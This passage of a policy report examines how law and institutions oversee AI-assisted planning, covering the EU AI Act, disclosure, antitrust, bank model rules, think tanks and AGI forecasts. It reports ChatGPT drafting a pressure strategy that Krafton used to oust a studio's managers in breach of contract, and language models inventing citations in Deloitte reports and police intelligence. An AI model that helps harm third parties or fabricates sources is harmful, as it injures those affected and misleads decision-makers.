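The redundancy plan is the hardest of these to classify. The list includes systems intended for decisions that affect the termination of employment contracts, and closing a plant terminates hundreds of them. The workers could argue that a system built to recommend closures belongs on the list, especially as the Act's preamble cites people's livelihoods as a concern. The company could reply that its system forecasts demand, and that managers decide later what happens to each employee. That argument seems stronger for a general forecast than for a tool designed to choose which jobs to cut.

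Whether the Act classifies a system as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. Developers don't usually market general chatbots as tools for choosing whom to dismiss. But if a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the Act can treat the company as the provider, which has much heavier testing and documentation duties. It is debatable whether typing a list of employees into a chatbot is enough to change its purpose, so a company that does this risks taking on those duties.

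There is also an exception for a listed system that doesn't materially influence a decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. A company might claim this exception by arguing that its AI only organised staff files before managers chose whom to dismiss. But the exception doesn't apply if the system profiles individuals, which means evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work.

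Before a bank deploys a system to score individuals' credit, it must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights. None of these duties apply to a strategy of lending less to restaurant companies, even if the strategy leaves a town's restaurants without loans, because the list covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies.

A company usually couldn't escape the Act by calling its work research. One exemption covers systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A commercial chatbot that a strategy department uses to study the Polish market doesn't qualify. Another exemption covers research on AI systems before they go on sale, so it matters mainly to developers. The separate rules for developers of the most powerful models don't make a customer's business planning a regulated use.

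Employment law protects the manufacturer's workers more than the AI Act does. If an employer plans enough redundancies, EU law requires it to consult workers' representatives in good time about ways to avoid or reduce them. The employer must give the representatives its reasons and other relevant information. If an AI forecast is the main reason for closing the plant, the representatives have a good argument for seeing it.

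### What listed companies tell investors

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose important risks and forbids them to mislead investors. A listed manufacturer that expected material costs from closing a plant would generally have to announce the closure within four business days of committing to it. The announcement would have to explain the circumstances behind the decision, but the rule doesn't specifically require the company to say whether AI recommended it.

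The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company isn't liable to investors under the main antifraud rule for a pure omission, though it can be liable for a half-truth. If the manufacturer never mentions how it forecasts demand, investors will struggle to sue over the chatbot. They have a better case if it tells them that its experienced economists prepare every forecast when a chatbot does the work.

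Regulators have so far pursued companies for exaggerating their use of AI more than for concealing it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. A company that overstates how much AI contributes to its strategy may therefore face a greater legal risk than one that never mentions AI.

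Many companies now disclose AI risks in general terms. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memo from the accounting firm EY, Henderson and Smith report that 22% of the Fortune 100 flagged AI errors, misleading output or bias as material risks in their 2025 annual reports. Only 12% disclosed that their directors had received AI education or training. A warning that AI can make mistakes may help a company defend itself in court, but investors can't learn from it whether AI shaped the company's acquisition strategy or who checked its forecasts.

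### Banks' models

Banks come closest to having to keep a planning record. American regulators set a precedent in 2011 with guidance that asked banks to have qualified people, independent of a model's builders, challenge its assumptions and results. Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, which took effect in 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must keep an inventory of models, rank them by risk and arrange independent validation. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole system.

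The British definition of a model includes quantitative methods that produce qualitative output, so it could cover a language model that recommends leaving the mortgage market. It is less clear whether the definition covers a boardroom agent like the one Lloyds is trying out, if the agent mainly summarises papers. Any chatbot that directors use without reporting it will also be missing from the inventory.

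These rules provide prior review, but only to protect the bank, its depositors and the financial system from bad models. A supervisor can ask to see the validation of a model that recommended closing 50 branches, but the customers who lose their branches can't. The model may pass validation if it correctly predicts that the closures will raise profits, regardless of how they affect customers.

### Shared pricing software

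Competition law is more useful to outsiders, because customers who pay too much can often sue. It forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, even if software makes the arrangement for them. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data on rents and that its software used the pooled data to recommend what each should charge. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that its software would stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents. The company could still train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old.

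Competitors don't break antitrust law just by using the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not allege that the software shared the hotels' confidential information. California has since tightened its own law. From January 2026, it specifically forbids using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it makes such cases easier to bring.

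European law can hold a company responsible for passively accepting price coordination through a shared system. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system in Lithuania messaged travel agencies to say that it was capping their discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the arrangement unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting or reporting it. A company that learns its planning software coordinates prices with competitors would therefore be unwise to keep using it without objecting or reporting the coordination.

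If the twelve manufacturers each ask the same model for advice separately, using only their own data and public information, they probably don't break competition law, even if the region loses every plant as a result. The law would be much more likely to apply if a consultancy fed all twelve order books into one system and advised each firm how much capacity to remove. Competition law is aimed at coordination, but firms can do just as much damage by separately making the same mistake.

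### Listed and privately held companies

Directors of listed and private corporations in Delaware owe broadly the same duties, but those duties matter less when the directors own all the shares. If two sisters own the manufacturer and are its only directors, no other shareholder can complain that they followed a chatbot's advice. Delaware also lets the owners of a limited liability company, another common type of private business, agree to remove the managers' fiduciary duties altogether, but not the duty to perform the contract in good faith.

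Shareholders in listed and private Delaware corporations can ask to inspect company records for a proper purpose. A 2025 change in the law mostly limits them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. They may get the closure paper, but probably not the prompts used to prepare it.

Listed and private companies differ most in what the public can read about them. A listed manufacturer has to report its results and important risks, so investors and journalists may notice a struggling plant long before the board votes on it. Private companies disclose much less, although large British ones generally have to publish a statement on how their directors considered employees and other interests. A private company's bank may demand forecasts before it lends, but the bank has little reason to show them to the workers.

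The AI Act, employment law and competition law apply whether or not a company sells shares to the public. A family firm that uses AI to rank its German employees for dismissal will face the same duties for high-risk AI as a listed competitor. If it uses AI only to decide that its German plant should close, the workers may first learn of the plan when consultation begins, and may never find out that AI recommended it.

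## How have failures in AI-assisted planning come to light?

Known failures have mostly surfaced because someone sued and obtained internal messages, or because a reader noticed that a published report cited things that don't exist. Lawsuits and readers expose different kinds of failure, and neither is likely to reveal a bad forecast that stays inside a company.

### Krafton's plan to avoid a payment

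The best-documented case appears in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), an opinion by a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between companies.

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an extra payment, called an earnout, that depended on the studio's later revenue. Once revenue in the studio's best four consecutive quarters passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for each further dollar, up to a maximum of $250 million at revenue of about $150 million. The contract left the two founders and Ted Gill, who ran the business, in control of operations, including launch dates. Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct, such as intentional dishonesty.

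By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* that August. Krafton's finance team expected the launch to trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case, while Krafton's own analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Between the earnout's threshold and its cap, every dollar of sales cost Krafton more than three dollars, so the company had a strong reason to want the game released after the earnout period ended. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

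On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the three men, even for good cause, probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, and complained to Park that its answer, too, was that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

He kept consulting it. At ChatGPT's suggestion he formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT then drafted a strategy for what to do if there was no deal. It advised Krafton to:

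- present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust;
- lock down the publishing rights and access to the game's code;
- prepare legal materials and log all communications;
- offer important staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements in case people left;
- combine legal and financial pressure with softer offers, so that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise.

Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, so the studio couldn't release anything there. Its lawyers wrote to demand that the founders return to their old jobs. When talks stalled on 27 June, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, told Kim that a takeover might be easier. Kim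 replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton fired all three men, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later. Krafton then changed its explanation, claiming that the founders had hidden how little they worked and that all three men had downloaded company data. Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. She called the downloads wrong, but concluded that the men had meant to protect the studio's work from the takeover.

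On 16 March 2026 she ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill as chief executive, ordered Krafton to give him back access to Steam, and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time he had been out of the job. She didn't reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the studio's control over its operations.

Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling and that the claims for damages were still open, according to Wccftech's *Judge Orders KRAFTON to Reinstate Unknown Worlds CEO, Restore Steam Access*. The studio's leaders went back to court and accused Krafton of contempt for announcing a May release without their authorisation, according to the summary site Game Industry Library. The two sides then settled. Krafton disclosed on 1 July 2026 that the other side had withdrawn the suit, but the South Korean news site iNews24 noted that Krafton didn't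 reveal the terms. Gill left again under the settlement, and the studio's staff were to receive bonuses, according to Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026). The court therefore never decided how much the takeover had cost the sellers.

### What ChatGPT contributed

Before ChatGPT gave him a plan, Kim already wanted to avoid the earnout, had thought of delaying the game and was considering firing the three men. On 20 May he told one of the founders that paying the earnout could sharply reduce the studio's book value, and asked whether there was any need to rush the release. About a week later, a Krafton employee wrote that people seemed to be inventing excuses not to pay. Kim was considering the dismissals by the time Park warned him against them.

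ChatGPT suggested the task force and provided an organised list of tactics. Krafton's actions closely matched that list, which is good evidence that the advice influenced the company. But an executive who wants to stop a game's release doesn't need AI to think of taking over the Steam account, and Yoon and Kim agreed on the takeover themselves. Without ChatGPT, Krafton might have moved more slowly or chosen different tactics, but it would still have had the same reason to act.

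ChatGPT's first answer was sound, as the ruling confirmed. The failure came when Kim asked how to get his way without a deal and the model helped him, which is a different problem from an invented source or an overconfident forecast. The passage of the strategy that Will quotes does not warn that locking down the publishing rights might itself break the contract, though a warning may appear elsewhere in the document. The strategy did recommend that Krafton seek outside advice.

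### The deleted chats

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted specific, relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one with ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. The court knew about that exchange only from his testimony and the message he had sent Park. The later strategy document probably survived because he had shared it with Yoon. If Kim had kept ChatGPT's answers to himself, the court might have learned very little about them.

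The deletion also limits what anyone can conclude about ChatGPT's role. In the deleted conversations, it may have warned Kim several more times, or it may have suggested the dismissals.

A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a Delaware judge can presume that deleted material was unfavourable if someone destroyed it deliberately or recklessly. Park had raised the risk of litigation by early June, so Kim would have struggled to argue that he didn't expect a lawsuit. But Will recorded the deletion in a footnote without saying when or why he did it, and she didn't base her remedy on it. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger of the law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the deletion might matter more when the court considered damages, but the parties settled first.

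### Whether prompts are privileged

Discovery lets each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other, and a saved AI chat is a document much like an email. A company can withhold the chat if it is privileged. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that an executive who consults a chatbot directly may have no privilege to claim, because a chatbot isn't a lawyer. Dhanawade and colleagues give the same warning and add that the Krafton opinion sets no new legal standard for the use of AI.

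Two federal rulings from February 2026 came closer to the question. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge let prosecutors see documents that a man accused of fraud had produced with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and then sent to his lawyers. The judge reasoned that Claude wasn't a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the man no good reason to expect confidentiality, and that his lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. The ruling might have been different if they had.

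In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan judge refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. He relied on the work-product doctrine, a separate protection for what a party prepares for litigation. He also saw ChatGPT as a tool, so typing into it didn't amount to showing her work to her opponent. The two outcomes are partly compatible because she was acting as her own lawyer, but the judges disagreed about whether people give up confidentiality by using a chatbot. Neither ruling binds Delaware's courts.

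Ordinary strategy is unlikely to qualify under either approach. If the manufacturer's chief executive asks a chatbot whether to close the plant, she is seeking business advice, and copying in a lawyer wouldn't change that. She would have a better claim if the company's lawyer had asked her to organise the facts with AI for a dispute with the union. If Kim had asked a lawyer, rather than ChatGPT, for a response strategy, Krafton might have been able to withhold much of it from the court.

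### Published reports with invented sources

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the rules and software behind automated penalties for people on unemployment benefits. The government could use it to decide what to change, though it wasn't a strategic plan.

Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report Deloitte had written for an Australian government department credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, well outside her field. He found around 20 errors, including references to academic work that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* reported the problems in August. In October the department replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed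 for the first time that Deloitte had used a language model. The department had licensed the model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

The department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. Rudge was unconvinced, because the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He inferred that the original claims had never rested on any particular evidence. A recommendation can be correct despite a false reference, but correcting the reference doesn't fix the reasoning if the writer reached the conclusion first and looked for support afterwards.

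The Canadian case involves a ten-year strategic plan for staffing Newfoundland and Labrador's health service, which the province released in May 2025. The health service had paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly C$1.6 million to prepare it. In November *The Independent*, a local news site, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false. One credited a real professor with a paper she hadn't written. Deloitte said that AI hadn't written the report but had supported a small number of research citations. It said it would correct those citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

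In Britain, questions from a parliamentary committee led to the disclosure of an AI error in police intelligence. In October 2025 West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match in Birmingham. The force's intelligence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. When the committee asked about it, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, denied that AI was the source. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot. An official inspection also found that the force had looked for evidence to support the ban it wanted. Guildford retired that month. Here too, AI supplied something that suited the outcome people wanted, although in this case it was false.

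### What each route can find

Outside readers need few resources and can be fast. Rudge needed only the published report and knowledge of his field, and the press reported the errors within about two months. The Canadian plan, however, had been public for six months before the press reported its false citations. Readers can discover that a cited book doesn't exist, but they can't see the prompts, the rejected options or an omitted forecast. In both Deloitte cases, the firm or its client could say that the recommendations were sound, and outsiders had no access to the working papers that might have shown otherwise.

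A lawsuit can expose much more of an organisation's internal records. The trial record in the Krafton case held 1,538 exhibits and 17 transcripts of pre-trial testimony, which let Will compare Krafton's public explanation with its executives' private messages. But lawsuits are expensive, and the former shareholders had up to $250 million at stake. They sued over a broken contract, not over the use of AI. ChatGPT's role emerged because Kim had mentioned it to colleagues in messages that were relevant to the dispute. A court may never look for AI use if nobody has mentioned it.

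Journalists often depend on what readers or litigants have already found. According to Pape's *Million-dollar drama surrounding "Subnautica 2"*, the games news site Kotaku used documents from the ousted managers to report in November 2025 that Kim had used ChatGPT to look for a way around the earnout. The report appeared four months before the ruling. Press coverage can still matter a great deal when no court is involved, because a firm may ignore a letter from one academic more easily than a newspaper story about its work for the government.

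Both governments published Deloitte's work with the false citations in it, although clients should be the best placed to find errors, since they can refuse to pay and can write access to prompts and drafts into the contract. The Australian department had even licensed the AI tool. Clients have a reason to keep quiet about the mistakes they catch, because a company gains little by announcing that it rejected a consultant's flawed draft. Organizations have a similar reason to keep quiet about mistakes caught by their own internal checks. The public knows about the invented papers in RAND's drafts only because RAND chose to describe them.

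### The failures that nobody finds

Known cases are a poor guide to how AI-assisted planning usually fails, because some failures are much easier to discover than others. Nobody has measured the real numbers, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 AI-assisted plans go wrong in a year. In 100 cases, an organisation publishes a report with invented sources, and outsiders notice 30 of them. In the other 900, a company keeps a bad forecast to itself, and outsiders notice nine. Invented sources would then account for 77% of known failures (30 of 39) but only 10% of all failures.

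To expose a private plan, someone usually needs a reason to suspect it, a way to get the records, and standing (the legal right to bring a case). The studio's former shareholders had all three. If the manufacturer closes its plant because a model misread the order book, the workers may have a right to consultation and some information. The owner of the café across the road has no such rights and can't sue the directors under company law.

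The people harmed might not even know that a mistake had occurred, because closing a loss-making plant would look reasonable to almost everyone.

The known cases can't show how often AI-assisted planning fails, because no one has counted all the plans that used AI, including those that turned out well. A dramatic lawsuit might make AI advice look more dangerous than it is, and the lack of public information about most private plans might make it look safer.

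Better models could leave more failures undetected. If models stop inventing sources, published reports will become more accurate, but readers will lose the clue that led Rudge to look more closely at Deloitte's review.

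## Who checks the work of think tanks and independent researchers?

Nobody outside a think tank has to check its analysis before a minister relies on it. Regulators, funders, volunteers and readers mostly check the organisation's finances or its finished text, neither of which reveals much about what AI contributed. Independent researchers usually have even fewer people who could catch a mistake before publication.

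### From a think tank to a minister

Suppose a think tank wants the government to cut energy taxes for factories like the manufacturer's. It asks a language model how many plants the cut would save, multiplies the answer by the average number of workers and publishes a report saying the cut would protect 40,000 jobs. Newspapers repeat the number. A minister's adviser asks the think tank for a two-page memo, and an official copies the number into the minister's briefing. The number then ends up in the notes that explain a tax bill to parliament.

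| Stage | Who could check the number | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report | Colleagues, trustees and any reviewers the think tank invites | The think tank decides whether to ask them |
| Published report | Readers, journalists and rival think tanks | They may not see the prompts or the working |
| Private memo | The adviser and officials who receive it | They have little time, and nobody else sees the memo |
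| Minister's briefing | Government analysts | They may trust a number that is already well known |
| Bill | Legislators, their staff and the public | They may not know where the number came from |

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, estimated in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. It then excluded professions with severe staff shortages, where it expected AI to reduce unpaid overtime rather than jobs. The remaining savings came to £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs, if the government used AI to the fullest possible extent.

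Tony Blair launched the work on 9 July 2024, five days after a general election, and *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024) reported it to civil servants the same day. According to 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, the Tony Blair Institute had ChatGPT make the central prediction after deciding that basing one on expert interviews would be too hard. The executive summary gives the savings but doesn't mention ChatGPT, so an adviser who read only the summary wouldn't have known it was used.

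The result depends heavily on the prediction. If AI saved only half as much time, the gross saving would fall to £20.5 billion and the net saving to £16.5 billion, assuming the same running costs of about £4 billion. The full paper from the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) charts how the results change with the cost and speed of the rollout, but that test can't show whether ChatGPT judged the tasks correctly. TBI told its critics that it had trained its own version of ChatGPT, according to an update to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024). The method may have been reasonable, but the public argument about it began only after the launch.

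There is no evidence that TBI's number reached a minister's briefing. In January 2025 the government published a similar-looking estimate of £45 billion, but Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* traces it to officials' own analysis. The government's estimate also faced questions that TBI's didn't. In March a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had calculated it. Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) shows that the technology department answered two weeks later, calling the analysis "detailed" and attributing £36 billion to automating routine tasks. In a separate note, a minister disclosed that officials had applied findings about central government, the health service and the police to the whole public sector. Members of the Lords can't put written questions to a think tank, though a parliamentary committee can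 call its staff as witnesses.

Other official documents besides Deloitte's reports have contained false references. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency in which, by one count, 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Officials who miss invented papers in their own documents could easily miss a weak estimate in outside research.

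### What the existing checks cover

Most British think tanks are charities. The Institute of Development Studies' *Transparency around funding sources just one step to ethical funding* describes strong legal checks on party-political influence, conflicts of interest and financial recklessness, but no rule on how much detail a charity must give about its funders. Trustees must make sure their charity serves its purpose. They could ask how researchers use AI, but charity law doesn't specifically require them to.

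Charity regulators sometimes object to a report's content. In 2018 the Charity Commission, which covers England and Wales, made the Institute of Economic Affairs take down a report on Brexit because the report was too one-sided for an educational charity. The Commission issued a formal warning the next year, which it later withdrew. The dispute concerned political balance, so a balanced report with a badly made forecast might not have attracted the regulator's attention.

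American tax law limits how much a research charity can lobby, but nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. This condition is closer to a test of quality, but no official applies it to a report before publication.

Lobbying registers in the UK and the US don't cover everyone who lobbies. The UK's statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so a think tank employee can normally present the think tank's own report to a minister without registering. The US register covers employees only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client or employer.

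Foreign-agent laws apply when someone acts for a foreign government or, in the United States, for certain other foreign interests. A grant alone doesn't necessarily make a think tank an agent, because the laws generally require some direction or control. American agents must label the material they distribute, and since July 2025 the UK has required people to register political work directed by a foreign power. A minister could learn from these rules who was behind the energy-tax report, but not that a language model had produced its jobs estimate.

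Peer review is the existing check most likely to find that out. Think tanks can send drafts to outside experts, and RAND put its AGI report through internal review, but neither is compulsory. Reviewers also miss things. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers journal articles in a large biomedical index, including one in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented. Researchers disagree about the remedy. One researcher behind the analysis would retract a paper if the invented references are central to its conclusions and would normally correct it if they are incidental. A journal can at least attach a permanent notice to the paper, while a think tank can replace a file on its website without telling readers.

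Funders have more power than reviewers because they can withhold money, but they may use that power to demand faster work. An author at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, sees early signs that funders will expect AI to shorten research that used to take six months. The author disagrees and thinks that think tanks doing their job well may publish less. If a funder pays for half the time because AI can write the draft, the think tank may have less time to check it. On Think Tanks wants funders to pay for training, secure systems and editing as part of the cost of reliable research.

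A think tank has a reason to be careful even if no funder or regulator asks it to be, because mistakes can damage its reputation. But a mistake does so only if somebody finds it, and a flawed report that nobody checks can help the think tank's reputation as much as a good one.

### How the transparency ratings work

Two small projects put pressure on think tanks by grading what they disclose about their funding. Transparify has rated think tanks around the world, and Who Funds You? rates British ones. The table simplifies the criteria in Transparify's answers to common questions and Who Funds You?'s *Methodology*.

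| Level | Transparify | Who Funds You? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Five stars: all donors, with amounts and the projects they paid for | A: all funders of £5,000 or more, with exact amounts |
| Good | Four stars: donors above $5,000 in at least four precise brackets, with no more than 15% anonymous | B: funders behind at least 85% of that money, in precise bands |
| Middling | Three stars: all or most donors in two or three broad brackets | C: funders behind at least 50% of that money, in precise or broad bands |
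| Poor | One or two stars: some or many donors, with little or no financial detail | D: only some funders |
| Worst | No stars: no relevant information | E: little or no relevant information |

Transparify's *What do we rate?* explains that two people score each organisation without seeing each other's result, and an adjudicator settles any differences. Who Funds You? has at least two people review each grade and lets the think tank respond first. Both projects limit the ratings of organisations that get much of their money from anonymous sources.

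Neither Who Funds You? nor Transparify can be sure that a donor list is complete. Asked how it knows that organisations are telling the truth, Who Funds You? answers in its *FAQs*, "We don't." In October 2026 it agreed to add an E* grade for organisations that appear to hide their funding deliberately. Transparify has a "deceptive" category for the same problem. Who Funds You? also lacks the resources to keep assessing every British think tank it can, so *The Ratings* now concentrates on the most influential ones and those with the worst records.

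These modest projects can still change behaviour. CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations* credits Transparify with helping to persuade dozens of think tanks to publish their funders. But On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that 18 of the 50 leading American think tanks still disclosed nothing about their funding, although the 50 together had received at least $110 million from foreign governments in five years.

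The ratings cover funding disclosure, not research methods. Transparify states that it doesn't look into think tanks' research output, and that funding is only one part of transparency. A careful institute with secret donors could get no stars and an E. The think tank behind the energy-tax report could get five stars and an A if it published every donor, the exact amounts and what each donation paid for, even if a chatbot had invented the figure of 40,000 jobs.

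A similar rating for AI use would be harder to produce. Anyone can see that a donor list is missing, but a report that doesn't mention AI may have been written without it. Raters could check whether a think tank publishes an AI policy and a note on methods, though they would have to take the contents largely on trust.

### What think tanks propose for themselves

American think tanks have no shared code of ethics like the one many journalists follow. People at On Think Tanks' 2025 conference discussed a standard covering research methods and conflicts of interest as well as funding. The Center for Global Development's *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks* calls for each organisation to write an "AI Constitution" on which tools staff should use and how. Such a document could help staff who want to act responsibly, but outsiders would need a way to check whether anyone followed it.

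The Iraqi organisation iNNOV8 has gone further with DARA, its AI researcher. It keeps DARA's papers separate from work by its human researchers and has promised to publish the method and, where possible, the prompts. Readers could then see, for example, whether staff had asked only for arguments in favour of a policy.

DARA's first paper separates the questions of whether staff may use AI, whether they must disclose it and whether the result is good enough to publish. A think tank can therefore disclose its use of AI honestly and still publish a bad report. The paper also sorts AI use by how much it affects the analysis:

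- Researchers may use AI for limited, mechanical tasks while they keep control of the analysis.
- If AI makes a more substantial contribution, the work needs closer supervision and explicit disclosure.
- AI should not replace people in collecting original data, working with communities or arguing about what ought to happen.

These categories will be difficult to apply to strategy because even a seemingly mechanical task, such as listing policy options, can affect the analysis. If the model leaves out cheaper loans for struggling factories, the think tank may never compare them with the tax cut. On Think Tanks suggests a useful test for AI drafts: whether a named researcher can defend every analytical claim in the final version. That test would have exposed the energy-tax estimate if the researcher couldn't explain where it came from, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the missing option.

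On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026), a proposal from China, argues that an institute's name and its experts' reputations are no longer enough reason to trust its work, and that others should be able to check how the institute produced it. Each institute would decide which tasks AI may do and which data staff may enter, log the important steps, have people review critical judgements and state who is responsible. These measures would create much of a planning record, and if a forecast turned out to be wrong, managers could trace the mistake to a source, a model or a person.

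The proposal builds on an initiative that the organisers of a Chinese think-tank symposium issued in September 2025. It calls for standard procedures and internal review at every stage of research, with outside experts "as necessary", but the institute would decide when it needed them. A good log would also help the public only if the institute let someone outside see it. Many Chinese think tanks belong to the state or to universities, so officials may have more access to their files than to a private institute's.

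### Researchers without an institution

An employer can keep a researcher's files, order a correction and dismiss someone who fabricates evidence. An ethics committee can ask how a study might harm its participants, and an editor can refuse to publish an unsupported claim. Someone who posts forecasts on her own website has none of these checks unless she arranges them. She can ask friends to review a draft, but she chooses the friends and can ignore their comments.

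Preprint servers, which host papers that may not have been peer reviewed, add a light check. The server most AI researchers use, arXiv, doesn't allow AI tools as authors, expects authors to report significant use of them and holds authors responsible for everything in the paper. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and resembles research, but they don't verify its conclusions. Since October 2025, its computer science section has generally accepted literature reviews and position papers only after peer review elsewhere, because AI had made them so easy to produce.

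Forums set their own rules for AI-assisted writing. Since 2025, LessWrong, where much of the debate about AGI takes place, has expected people who post such writing to check it, add significant value and stand behind it. Moderators usually reject AI-written posts from new users. These rules may keep out careless work, but a fluent writer with a good reputation could still post a forecast that a model largely produced. Anyone who dislikes the rules can also publish elsewhere.

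Grant-makers could ask more of the researchers they fund. Wellcome and several other British funders require applicants to acknowledge AI use in their applications, but that rule doesn't necessarily cover the research that follows. A private funder could make outside review or a planning record a condition of the grant, though such conditions wouldn't apply to researchers who live on savings or readers' subscriptions.

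### Checking forecasts about AGI

Independent forecasts of AGI can influence governments and companies years before anyone knows whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues want influential models in this field to get the same kind of adversarial scrutiny as climate and economic models. Critics would challenge the main assumptions, vary the inputs to see how much the results change, and compare predictions with events. The forecasters should also be independent of the organisations whose future they are predicting, and several institutions should share the checking so it can continue over time.

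Sarma and colleagues discuss research about AI, which was not necessarily written by AI. Their own report is about AI and was also largely written by it.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has made one of the more thorough attempts to check its own work. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

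The result depends partly on how the group averaged its scores. Seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged the scores within each subject and then averaged across subjects, to give computing power less weight. A plain average would have given 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. The group's reason was sensible, and it published the alternatives, so readers can disagree with its choice.

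It also admitted that one of its original graphs was wrong. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model. The group's prediction was therefore either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which version counts.

Readers found other weaknesses. One asked how the AI Futures Project could grade a claim that companies would update models "frequently" when it had never defined the word. Another questioned the data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the group conceded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. It explained that an important experiment hadn't come out when it made the estimate.

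The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it has graded, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. We can't tell whether that is good without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time, because the same rate would be excellent for predictions that seemed unlikely and poor for ones that seemed nearly certain.

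Review by outsiders can remove some of the conflict of interest. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post, grades someone else's well-known prediction of AGI by 2027. It rates three major claims as on track and one as clearly wrong, leaves the other four undecided, and specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Surveys also help, because many people answer the same questions before the results are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, though the AI Futures Project helped write it. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on a coding test by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%.

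Grading predictions still falls short of the stress-testing that Sarma and colleagues want. *AI 2027* could have been right about every event in 2025 and still be wrong about superintelligence, because its later predictions rely on assumptions that weren't tested in 2025. Governments may also have to make decisions before those later predictions can be graded.

### Published work and private advice

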